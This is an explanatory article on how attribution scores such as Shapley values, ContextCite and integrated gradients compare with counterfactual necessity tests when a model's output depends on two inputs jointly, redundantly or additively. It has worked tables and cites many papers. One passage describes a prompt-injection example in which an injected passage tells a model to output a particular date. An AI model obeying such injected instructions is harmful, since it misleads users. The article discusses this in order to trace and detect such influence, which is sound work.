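# Attribution scores and counterfactual tests of necessity when a model's output needs two inputs together

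## What does it mean for an output to need two inputs?

Attribution methods and necessity tests are two ways to find out which parts of its input a machine learning model relied on for a given output. An attribution method gives each part an attribution score, a number representing how much of the output the method credits to that part. A necessity test removes or changes a part and checks whether the output still occurs. The two methods give much the same result when an answer depends on a single passage, but their results can differ when it depends on two passages together.

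A user asks a language model who is taller, Alice or Charlie. The prompt contains two passages, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", and the model answers "Alice". This example comes from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tracing a model's answer back to the passages behind it. Neither passage mentions both Alice and Charlie, so a model that relies on the passages needs both to answer.

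Two passages allow four runs: the prompt contains neither passage, only the first, only the second, or both. A run scores 1 if the model answers "Alice" and 0 otherwise. The scores here are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the conjunctive case. The zeros are an idealisation. Wang and colleagues claim only that with one passage the probability of the answer "may not be large", and a model that must pick one of two names will sometimes answer "Alice" with no passages. The zeros fit a model that declines to answer unless the passages settle the question.

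If the passages are instead "Alice is taller than Charlie" and "Charlie is shorter than Alice", either one is enough for the answer. This is the redundant case, which philosophers call overdetermination. Wang and colleagues give an adversarial example in which a user asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date, and the other is an injected instruction telling the model to output that same date. Redundancy also arises without an attacker, because many systems fetch passages by search before the model answers, and those passages overlap. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reproduces this by adding partial or near-duplicate copies of retrieved passages to the prompt.

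In the additive case each passage adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other does. Say each is worth 0.5.

| Passages in the prompt | Conjunctive | Redundant | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let x₁ be 1 when the first passage is in the prompt and 0 when it is not, and define x₂ likewise for the second. The conjunctive score is min(x₁, x₂), the redundant score is max(x₁, x₂), and the additive score is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. All three scores are 1 when both passages are present and 0 when neither is, so comparing the full prompt with an empty one cannot tell the cases apart. The scores differ only when exactly one passage is present, in which case the conjunctive score is 0, the redundant score is 1, and the additive score is 0.5.

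A model either answers "Alice" or it doesn't, so a score of 0.5 in the additive column has to be something like a probability, or a running total that a threshold later turns into a decision. With a running total, the additive pair behaves like a conjunctive one if the output occurs only at 0.75 or above, and like a redundant one if 0.5 is enough. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal et al., 2021) gives an example with three inputs, worth 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, where the model outputs 1 when the total reaches 0.5. With all three present, the total is 0.6. Removing the first input leaves 0.2, so the output changes to 0, while removing the second leaves 0.5, so the output stays at 1. An output of 1 therefore needs the first input and at least one of the other two, even though the total is a simple sum.

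### Necessary, sufficient, jointly required

An input is any part of what the model receives that someone can remove or change on its own, such as a passage in a prompt, a picture next to a caption, or the income field in a loan application. Ablation means removing an input or replacing it with something neutral, then running the model again with everything else unchanged. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, test models that take both text and images. When they withhold an input, they generally also delete its name from the task description so that the prompt does not mention something the model cannot see.

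An input is necessary for an output if the output occurs with it but not without it, everything else being equal. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the output would not have occurred but for the input. The US Supreme Court described the procedure in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020): "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each lapse is a but-for cause, so a single output can have several necessary inputs. The conjunctive column shows the same pattern, since deleting either passage takes the score from 1 to 0.

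For models that make predictions from a list of features, *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves the matching result that a feature is necessary for a prediction if and only if changing only that feature to some other value changes the prediction. This allows more changes than deletion does. In the redundant case, deleting "Charlie is shorter than Alice" doesn't change the answer, but rewriting it as "Charlie is taller than Alice" may well change it. In the tables above, "necessary" means necessary under deletion.

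Under the definition that Mothilal and colleagues use, an input is sufficient if its presence guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Conjunctive passages are each necessary but not sufficient, and the reverse is true of redundant passages. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that a set of inputs can also be sufficient without being necessary, because inputs outside the set are important too.

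Papers differ on what counts as the output surviving when an input is removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) defines both notions by correctness, so a passage is necessary if removing it makes the model's answer wrong. Javadov and colleagues instead compare the model's answers with each other, whether or not they are right. Only the second definition is of much use for tracing the source of a wrong answer, because that answer was already wrong before any passage was removed.

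Two inputs are jointly required when the output occurs with both but not with either one alone or with neither. The run with neither input is needed because removing both can restore an output that removing either one stops. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows that if a case loses exactly one characteristic necessary for a decision, the decision must change, but if it loses several, the decision may stay the same. For example, when a hall light with a switch at each end is on, flipping either switch turns it off, but flipping both leaves it on. A language model could behave similarly if it has learned in training that Alice is taller and says so when given no documents, but replies that the document does not settle the matter when given one inconclusive document. Removing either passage from the full prompt would then stop the answer, so each passes the but-for test, but removing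 both would bring the answer back, so the pair is not jointly required.

People use "jointly necessary" for two opposite situations. In one, the output needs each of two inputs. In the other, the redundant case, removing both inputs stops the output but removing only one does not. The literature on causation has the same problem with its stock example, a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, treats lightning and match as separate causes when the fire needs both. When either would be enough, his definition makes the pair the cause and each event only part of it, because both would have to change to prevent the fire. By contrast, *What caused what?* (2017) treats the pair as the cause when the fire needs both, and one event or the other as the cause when either would be enough. *Causes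 and Explanations* (2013) uses two matches and says of the version in which one match alone would die down that "both matches are necessary". This is the ordinary sense, in which each input is needed, and "jointly required" is a safer name for it.

Javadov and colleagues measured how often real models need two inputs by running ten models on each input alone and on both together. They labelled an item BOTH if neither single-input answer matched the joint answer, and EITHER if each of them matched. On a task where the model names a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster, 38% of items were BOTH. The figure was only 14.3% when calculated from the models' own accounts of what each input alone would have supported. On two mathematical tasks that present the same problem as text and as a picture, BOTH was much rarer, at 0.2% and 10.9%.

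The 38% probably overestimates joint requirement. A match on the film task means an identical set of genres, so if the plot alone gives "drama", the poster alone gives "romance" and the two together give "drama, romance", the item counts as BOTH, even though each input only contributed its own genre. The design also has no run with neither input. Still, the figure is decent evidence that a single input often fails to reproduce the answer a model gives with two.

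### Two kinds of method

Attribution methods return a score or a ranking over inputs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several families of these methods for passages in a prompt. One ablates many different combinations of passages and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights become the scores. Another uses gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in each input's representation. A third estimates leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing one passage lowers the output's score. Leave-one-out scoring resembles a necessity test because it uses the same deletion, but it reports the size of the drop. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, are also attribution scores.

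A necessity test checks whether a particular change to the input changes the output. The simplest version deletes one input. More complex versions search for a counterfactual example, an altered copy of the input that differs as little as possible from the original and produces a different output. Mothilal and colleagues used this kind of search to check two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, on income and credit data. They found that the top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of their three datasets, changing features outside the top three yielded more counterfactual examples than changing any of the top three did. They tested models of tabular data, not language models, but a high-ranked feature can be unnecessary in any kind of model.

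### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

Both kinds of method produce numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, and the numbers mean different things.

Some attribution scores behave like probabilities because the method averages over randomly chosen partial inputs or rescales the scores to sum to one. Trinh and colleagues, for example, convert the scores from two of the methods they test into fractions of the total. A passage with a fraction of 0.5 has half of the total credit, and its fraction would still be 0.5 if every raw score doubled. The fraction does not mean that the answer had a 50% chance of failing without the passage.

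The other kind of number is the probability that a counterfactual statement is true. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, set out the version due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Someone took an aspirin and has no headache; how likely is it that they would have had one without the aspirin? In symbols, the probability that x was necessary for y is

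P(Y would be y′ if X were set to x′ | X = x, Y = y),

where x′ and y′ stand for the absence of x and y. The condition after the bar matters, because it restricts the question to cases in which input and output both actually occurred. For the full prompt this probability is 1 for each conjunctive passage and 0 for each redundant one.

A number's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Watson and colleagues define their own "probability of necessity" as the share of cases with the output in which the input was present. In the redundant column, with all four runs equally likely, three runs produce the answer and the first passage is present in two of them, so its value is 2/3. Pearl's quantity for the same passage in the full prompt is 0, because deleting the passage doesn't change the answer. Both numbers are correct, but only the second measures the effect of deleting the passage.

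People who use these methods usually want to act on the result. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because a joke comment from Reddit was in the model's context. An engineer who finds such a comment can remove it and check whether the advice goes away. With the *Andor* pair, the date doesn't change when the engineer removes the injected instruction, so the engineer may wrongly conclude that the instruction was harmless. It would have determined the answer by itself if the honest passage had been missing.

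A passage's attribution score also doesn't show whether a reader can verify the answer from that passage. In the conjunctive case, a citation to "Alice is taller than Bob" alone does not support the answer, however high that passage scores, and the reader has to open both passages. A passage can also fully support an answer while scoring close to zero. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of pandas, a software library for data analysis. The model may have already learned this in training, in which case what it learned acts as a second, redundant input and removing the page hardly affects the answer. A system that discards low-scoring passages could then remove the evidence a reader needs to verify the answer.

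Whether two passages are jointly required or redundant matters most directly when someone is shortening a prompt. If both are required, both have to stay. If they are redundant, one can go, but a tool that tests passages one at a time will mark each as safe to delete, and deleting both loses the answer.

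## How do attribution methods divide credit between two required inputs?

Three common attribution methods are the Shapley value, a linear fit to random deletions, and integrated gradients. On the tables in the previous section, all three give each passage a score of ½, whether the pair is conjunctive, redundant or additive. Each method averages the effect of adding a passage with the other passage present and with it absent, and these averages are equal for these tables.

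Here v(∅) is the score of the empty prompt, v(1) and v(2) are the scores with only the first or only the second passage, and v(1, 2) is the score with both.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In machine learning the inputs take the place of the people. For input i out of n, the value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

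where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The first, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the inputs arrive in a random order.

Two passages can arrive in only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

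φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)].

Passage 1's score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 for the conjunctive pair, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 for the redundant pair, and ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ for the additive pair. All three equal ½, and passage 2 gets the same score in each case.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties. The scores add up to the difference between the full and the empty score (efficiency). Inputs that are interchangeable score the same (symmetry). An input that never changes anything scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the scores for each. Any method with efficiency and symmetry has to give each passage ½ here, because the two passages are interchangeable in all three tables and the total is always 1.

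Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, rewrite the formula to show how an input's half of the credit arises. With two inputs, an input's Shapley value is what it adds alone plus half of the interaction term (the score with both inputs, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither). A conjunctive passage adds 0 alone and has an interaction term of +1, while a redundant passage adds 1 alone and has an interaction term of −1, so both receive 0.5.

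The documentation of shapiq, a software package for computing interactions, includes *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, which explains a predicted price of $454,000 for a house near San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values. Separating out the interaction shows that longitude makes a large contribution on its own, while latitude contributes only in combination with longitude. The Shapley values alone do not show that difference.

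### A linear fit to random deletions

LIME is one of the methods that fit a simple formula to the results of many random deletions and use its weights as scores. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same idea to the sentences of a prompt. With two passages the formula is

v ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ again record which passages are present. The fit picks the intercept b and the weights w₁ and w₂ that make the squared errors as small as possible.

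ContextCite samples the passages to delete uniformly from all possible subsets, so it keeps each passage with probability ½. In a large sample, the four runs then occur equally often, and w₁ is the average score of the runs with passage 1 minus the average score of the runs without it. That difference is ½ for all three pairs (½ − 0 for the conjunctive pair, 1 − ½ for the redundant pair, and ¾ − ¼ for the additive pair).

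| | Conjunctive | Redundant | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each passage | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Intercept | −¼ | +¼ | 0 |
| Fitted score with neither, one, both | −¼, ¼, ¾ | ¼, ¾, 1¼ | 0, ½, 1 |
| Actual score with neither, one, both | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, ½, 1 |

The fitted line misses every run by ¼ in both the conjunctive and redundant cases, but in opposite directions. A measure of fit would therefore distinguish the additive pair, which the line fits perfectly, but would rate the other two equally. Only the intercept differs in all three cases. ContextCite's algorithm computes an intercept but returns the weights without it.

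Returning the intercept would help less than it appears to in the table. With two passages, the intercept equals v(∅) minus a quarter of the interaction term. An additive pair therefore also has an intercept of +¼ if the model gives the answer a quarter of the time with no passages. In a prompt of fifty sentences, a single intercept combines the interactions of every group of sentences.

ContextCite fits log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p, but its weights still don't distinguish the conjunctive case from the redundant one. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.02 where the tables have 0, and 0.98 where they have 1. The log-odds are then −3.89 and +3.89, and the fit gives each passage a weight of 3.89 in both cases. The additive pair, where either passage alone gives a probability of 0.5, also has these weights. The fitting procedure is LASSO, which adds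 a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. With the penalty of 0.01 that *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses in its version of ContextCite, each of these weights shrinks by 0.04.

KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, is also a linear fit. It weights each run that keeps k of n inputs by (n − 1) / [C(n, k) k (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. This weight is infinite for the empty and full prompts, so the method makes the fitted formula match both runs exactly. The intercept is then always v(∅), which is 0 in all three tables, so the fit no longer shows any difference between the cases.

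### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients measures how steeply the output rises with each input on the way from a baseline x′, a stand-in for "nothing there", to the actual input x. Its formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which averages the slope of f with respect to input i along the straight line between the two points.

The method needs a score for inputs that are only partly present, and the tables contain only zeros and ones. The multilinear form fills the gap. It treats x₁ and x₂ as the probabilities that each passage is present and takes the expected score, which gives

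- x₁x₂ for the conjunctive pair,
- x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for the redundant pair,
- ½x₁ + ½x₂ for the additive pair.

The functions x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ agree with min(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂), respectively, on all four runs. They are easier to work with because the slopes of min and max are undefined along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where integrated gradients needs them. At the point (α, α) on that line, the slope with respect to x₁ is α for the conjunctive pair, 1 − α for the redundant pair and ½ for the additive pair. Each of these slopes averages ½ along the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) shows that the method agrees with the Shapley value for every multilinear function.

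Neural networks are not multilinear, so integrated gradients can give two required inputs unequal credit. The function x₁²x₂ has the same scores as the conjunctive table for all four combinations of present and absent inputs, yet integrated gradients gives ⅔ to the first input and ⅓ to the second. This inequality comes entirely from how the function behaves when inputs are partly present, which no actual prompt produces.

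The scores also depend on the baseline. For x₁x₂, Sarpong and Commey move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. The first passage is now present from the start, so the path adds only the second. For the redundant pair, the same baseline gives 0 and 0. Integrated gradients with this baseline distinguishes the two cases because it is equivalent to removing only the second passage.

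### Why the halves agree

Suppose the other passage stays in the prompt with probability p. Adding a conjunctive passage raises the score by 1 if the other passage is present and by 0 otherwise, so its expected effect is p. A redundant passage raises the score by 1 only if the other passage is absent, so its expected effect is 1 − p. An additive passage always raises the score by ½.

| Keep probability of the other passage | Conjunctive | Redundant | Additive |
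|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (single insertion) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| p = ½ (linear fit) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| p = 1 (single removal) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average over all p (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The conjunctive and redundant effects are mirror images around p = ½, so a method that evaluates them at that point, or weights both sides of it evenly, gives the same score whether the effect rises or falls with p.

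The game theorist Guillermo Owen proved the general version in 1972, using the multilinear extension of a game, which is the same expected score as above for any number of players. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) set out the result in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. If every other input stays with probability p, independently of the rest, the expected effect of input i is

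eᵢ(p) = Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

and the Shapley value is the integral of eᵢ(p) from 0 to 1. To estimate it, as *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes, one can draw p at random, keep each other input with that probability, measure the effect of adding i, and average over many draws.

Liu and colleagues instead evaluate eᵢ(p) at evenly spaced values of p. At the two ends, they compute the single-insertion and single-removal effects exactly. For a model with up to 20 features, they use 11 points, and Simpson's rule for numerical integration gives each end a weight of 1/30 in the final score. The two end effects would distinguish a required pair from a redundant one, but the final score averages them with the values at the other points, which gives ½ for either kind of pair.

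The linear fit depends on the keep probability in the same way. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves that if each input is kept independently with probability p, the weights of the best linear fit equal these expected effects at p. Fitting at p = 0.9 would give 0.9 to each conjunctive passage and 0.1 to each redundant one, while fitting at p = 0.1 would give 0.1 to each conjunctive passage and 0.9 to each redundant one. At p = ½ the weights are the Banzhaf value, an older measure of voting power that averages an input's effect equally over all subsets of the other inputs.

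LIME's standard version for text does not keep words with probability ½. According to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, it first draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then draws which words to delete. It also gives texts with few deletions more weight in the fit. If a fraction p of the words remains, the weight is

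exp( −(1 − √p)² / (2ν²) ),

with ν = 0.25 by default. In a long text, the fit then averages the expected effects over p with a tilt towards nearly complete texts. That works out at about 0.63 for each of two required words and about 0.37 for each of two redundant ones. With equal weights for all texts both would be ½ again. So the default setting does pull the cases apart a little, but a user who sees only a score of 0.63 has no way to know that it isn't an additive word worth 0.63.

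The Shapley and Banzhaf values belong to a family that Robert Weber called probabilistic values. Each is a weighted average of an input's effects when added to sets of the other inputs, with weights that sum to one. In the version that *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) gives, a set's weight depends only on its size. With two inputs, each member of the family is therefore determined by w, the weight on an input's effect when the other input is present. A conjunctive passage scores w, a redundant passage scores 1 − w, and an additive passage scores ½.

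A required pair's scores add up to 2w, and the output they explain is 1, so the scores sum to the output only at w = ½. That is also the only weight at which required and redundant passages score the same, so a user who wants scores that sum to the output can't use them to tell required passages from redundant ones. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) generalizes the result about sums, proving that the Shapley value is the only size-weighted average whose scores always sum to the total.

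Larger groups behave similarly. If an output needs k inputs together, each has an expected effect of p^(k − 1), because all k − 1 partners have to be present. If any one of the k inputs is enough, the expected effect is (1 − p)^(k − 1). Averaged over p, both equal 1/k, so with five inputs the Shapley value of each is 0.2 in either case. The linear fit at keep probability ½ gives each input 1/16 in both cases. It would give 0.2 to each of five additive inputs worth 0.2, so for groups larger than two the fit separates additive inputs from the other two kinds.

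Some methods replace the even average. Chang and colleagues drop negative interactions from the sum because they think these come from redundancy or saturation and make important inputs look unimportant. Their rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, gives 1 to a redundant passage and ½ to a conjunctive or additive one. In their tracing tool, Wang and colleagues average only the largest measured effects, such as the top fifth, because they reason that measurements taken without a passage's partner in the prompt dilute its score. On the tables, this gives 1 to conjunctive and redundant passages and ½ to additive ones, so neither method distinguishes all three cases.

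A shortcut for long prompts can give two required passages unequal scores. Because the number of subsets doubles with each added passage, *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) tests a sliding window, which computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring passages while keeping all the others in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has two required passages and one irrelevant one, the model behaves the same whatever their order, and the window holds two passages. If the irrelevant passage comes last, the required passages score ½ and ¾. If it sits between them, they never share a window and both score 1, as they would if each were removed on its own.

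### A required input can rank last

In the examples so far the methods disagree about the size of the scores. They can also disagree about which input matters most. Let six passages produce the score

0.3x₆ + 0.7x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅.

Passages 1 to 5 might form a chain of comparisons from Alice down to Frank, worth 0.7 if complete and nothing if any of them is missing. Passage 6 is a vague remark that Alice is tall, worth 0.3 regardless of the others.

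| | Passage 6 | Each of passages 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single insertion | 0.30 | 0 |
| Linear fit, p = ½ | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Single removal | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The Shapley value splits the chain's 0.7 equally among its five links, so the vague remark in passage 6 ranks first, with more than twice the score of any link. It ranks last when passages are scored by removing them one at a time. Suppose the model answers "Alice" whenever the score is at least 0.5. Removing passage 6 leaves the score at 0.7, so the answer stays the same, but removing any one of the other five lowers the score to 0.3 and changes the answer. Passage 6 is therefore the only passage that can be removed without changing the answer, even though it has the highest Shapley value.

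The keep probability p also explains this reversal. Each link has an expected effect of 0.7p⁴, which exceeds 0.3 only when p is above about 0.81. Sampling that keeps half of the passages rarely keeps all four of the other links, so a link rarely has any effect in those samples.

Chang and colleagues give an example of a reversal caused by redundancy. Their function is

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

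Alone, input 8 adds 7 points and input 4 adds 4. Their Shapley values, 2.5 and 3.25, reverse that order because three other inputs can supply 6 of input 8's 7 points. Chang and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and treat it as a point against the Shapley value. That seems right if the question is what an input can do by itself. But removing input 8 from the full set lowers the output by only 1 point, while removing input 4 lowers it by 3, so the Shapley ranking is better here if the question is how much the output would fall without each input.

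### Common inputs score less than rare ones

A prompt can omit a passage, but a model that scores loan applications usually needs a value in every field. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, often handles a missing field by filling in values from other people's records and averaging the model's output over them. The attribution scores then depend on how common each value is among those people.

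Suppose a model approves a loan only for applicants who have both a bank account and a guarantor. In the population, 90% of applicants have an account and 10% have a guarantor, independently of each other. One applicant has both, and the model approves. The four expected scores are

- 0.09 with both fields filled from the population (0.9 × 0.1),
- 0.10 with only the account kept, since 10% of the replacements have a guarantor,
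- 0.90 with only the guarantor kept,
- 1 with both kept.

The account's Shapley value is ½(0.10 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.90) = 0.055, and the guarantor's is ½(0.90 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.10) = 0.855. Yet the model would reject this applicant if either one were missing. The account scores low because replacing its entry with someone else's usually puts an account back.

The account's score of 0.055 is weak evidence that the account is necessary. If the model instead approved anyone with an account or a guarantor, each would score 0.045, and removing this applicant's account would not change the decision. The account's score is only 0.01 higher under the original rule, which requires an account.

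The score of 0.855 is still valid as a measure of what sets this applicant apart from the average one, and the guarantor does matter far more to that difference. But it would be a mistake to use the scores to decide which document an applicant could safely leave out.

When fields are correlated, the scores also depend on how the method fills in missing fields. Suppose everyone with a guarantor also has a bank account, while the overall frequencies stay at 10% and 90%. One variant of SHAP fills a missing field only from people who match the applicant on the fields it keeps. When it keeps the guarantor but not the account, it always fills in an account anyway, so the account's score falls to about 0.006. Sarpong and Commey describe a long disagreement over which variant to prefer. Filling in fields independently tests the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a guarantor without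 an account, while matching mixes the model's behaviour with patterns in the population. They recommend that anyone who reports Shapley scores name the variant.

### Scores turned into shares

When an output needs two passages together, single removal gives each passage a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. Naudot and colleagues use this example to prove that single removal lacks efficiency, the property that scores add up to the output. The sum of 2 is valid because the whole output depends on each passage. But people often want scores they can read as percentages, and dividing each score by the total gives ½ and ½.

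The additive pair has removal scores of ½ and ½ both before and after normalising. Single removal correctly distinguished losing the whole answer from losing half of the score, but normalising erases that difference. The distortion grows with the number of required inputs. With five required passages, for example, each gets a share of only 20%.

For a redundant pair, both removal scores are 0, so the shares are undefined. In practice, small fluctuations determine the shares. If the measured drops are 0.02 and 0.01, the shares are 67% and 33%, and a passage whose removal makes almost no difference appears to account for two thirds of the answer.

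Trinh and colleagues use such shares to decide where a model's knowledge came from. They label a passage as the source of the information if its share is above the uniform share (one divided by the number of passages). Otherwise they infer that the model already knew the information from training. The rule fails when a prompt consists of two required passages. Each has a share of exactly ½, which is not above the uniform share, so the information in both counts as already known even though removing either passage prevents the model from answering. Their test prompts mix both kinds of passage, so this case need not arise there, but a share can still stay low purely because other passages are just as necessary.

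In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each attention head combines information from earlier positions in the text using attention weights that sum to one, so the weights are already shares. A large weight on a position means that the head draws heavily on it, but the weight does not measure what later parts of the model do with the information.

Suppose an attention head puts weight ½ on each of two passages. The first passage contributes the vector (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), so the head produces (½, ½). The passages are jointly required if a later layer outputs "Alice" only when both numbers are at least ¼, and redundant if it outputs "Alice" when either number is. The attention weights are the same in both cases. Deleting the second passage moves all the weight to the first and changes the head's result to (1, 0), which stops the answer in the joint case but not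 in the redundant case. The original weights can't be used to predict this difference, because they come from a single run in which both passages were present.

Each head's attention weights must also sum to one, so a passage can receive attention even when the model would have given the same answer from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attention by averaging the weights on each sentence over all heads and layers, then removing the highest-scoring sentences. On Llama-3-8B, average attention was almost as good as ContextCite at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely, but it did much worse on Phi-3-mini. They concluded that attention is "not consistently reliable" for this purpose.

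## Which interventions tell required, redundant and additive inputs apart?

The methods in the previous section average over several runs, and the average is ½ whether the pair is conjunctive, redundant or additive. The results of individual runs differ between the three cases, so a tester can tell them apart by checking each run separately. With two passages, the tester can remove one from the full prompt (single removal), add one to an empty prompt (single insertion), or remove both.

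### Removing one, inserting one, removing both

The table below adds three kinds of pair to the usual ones. In the fourth row, the model knows the answer from training and neither passage matters. In the fifth, the model needs the first passage to answer and the second is irrelevant. In the last row, the model answers with both passages or with neither, but not with only one, like the hall light with two switches.

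| Pair | Score with neither, first, second, both | Drop from removing the first | Gain from inserting the first | Drop from removing both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Redundant | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 0, ½, ½, 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Neither matters | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first matters | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
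| Both or neither | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

No single column distinguishes all six rows. Removing the first passage stops the answer both in a conjunctive pair and when the second passage is irrelevant. It has no effect in a redundant pair or when the model ignores both passages. Inserting the first passage alone has no effect in a conjunctive pair or when that passage never matters. Removing both passages gives the same drop in four of the six rows.

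Single removal and single insertion together do separate the rows, because between them they use all four runs. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction term:

[v(1, 2) − v(2)] − [v(1) − v(∅)] = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

The right-hand side treats the two passages alike, so the result is the same whichever passage the tester removes and inserts.

A value of +1 does not prove that the pair is jointly required. Suppose the model knows from training that Alice is taller, the second passage contains a misprint that makes it answer "Charlie", and the first passage corrects the misprint. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the interaction term is +1, even though the model answers "Alice" with no passages. A success in any of the three partial runs rules out joint requirement, so it makes sense to start with the one that seems most likely to succeed.

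Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, applied the four-run difference to robots that act on camera images, readings of their own position and a written instruction. Each input is one kind of information during one phase of the task, such as the wrist camera's image during the approach, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. They averaged the difference over many combinations of the other inputs. They read a positive value as consistent with inputs that complement each other, and a negative one as consistent with redundancy or with one input suppressing the other. In pairs with a negative value, the later input added about 3.3 times as much when they replaced the earlier one as when they left it in place. Redundant passages behave the same way, since each adds more when the other is missing.

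### The sign of a joint removal

Testing every pair takes a lot of computation. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest a check that takes less, which compares the effect of removing a whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time. For the first three rows of the table, the joint drop is always 1, while the single drops add up to 2 for the conjunctive pair, 0 for the redundant pair and 1 for the additive pair. The joint drop minus the sum is therefore −1, +1 and 0, which is the interaction term with its sign reversed.

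When inputs are redundant, removing them together changes the output more than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word doesn't change the output, but replacing every word does.

Researchers who remove internal parts of a model disagree about this sign. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven attention heads together from GPT-2 small, some of which back up others, lowered the score by 1.30, while removing them one at a time lowered it by a total of 0.67. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), removing two layers of the same model one at a time reduced performance by 0.374 and 0.517, and removing both reduced it by 1.107. Both papers treat the excess over the summed single removals as evidence of overlapping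 functions, which agrees with the table.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) instead labels a joint effect below the sum of the separate effects "redundancy". It therefore describes two groups of parts in a medical language model as redundant because their joint effect fell 1.806 short of the sum, which in the table is the sign of a required pair. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found joint effects of about 0.74 of the sum for pairs of features and 0.59 for triplets, and concluded that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once. Ratios below 1 are poor evidence against such gates, because two jointly required features would give a ratio of 1/2 and three would give 1/3. The paper also found that removing a third feature after two others usually did little, but this also happens when an output needs all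 three.

The confusion probably comes from using the word "synergy" for a whole that exceeds the sum of its parts. That description fits required inputs when they are added to an empty prompt, but not when they are removed from a full one, because removing the first already destroys the output and removing the second has no further effect.

### One required input and two interchangeable ones

Suppose a third passage repeats the second in other words:

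- A: "Alice is taller than Bob."
- B: "Bob is taller than Charlie."
- C: "Charlie is shorter than Bob."

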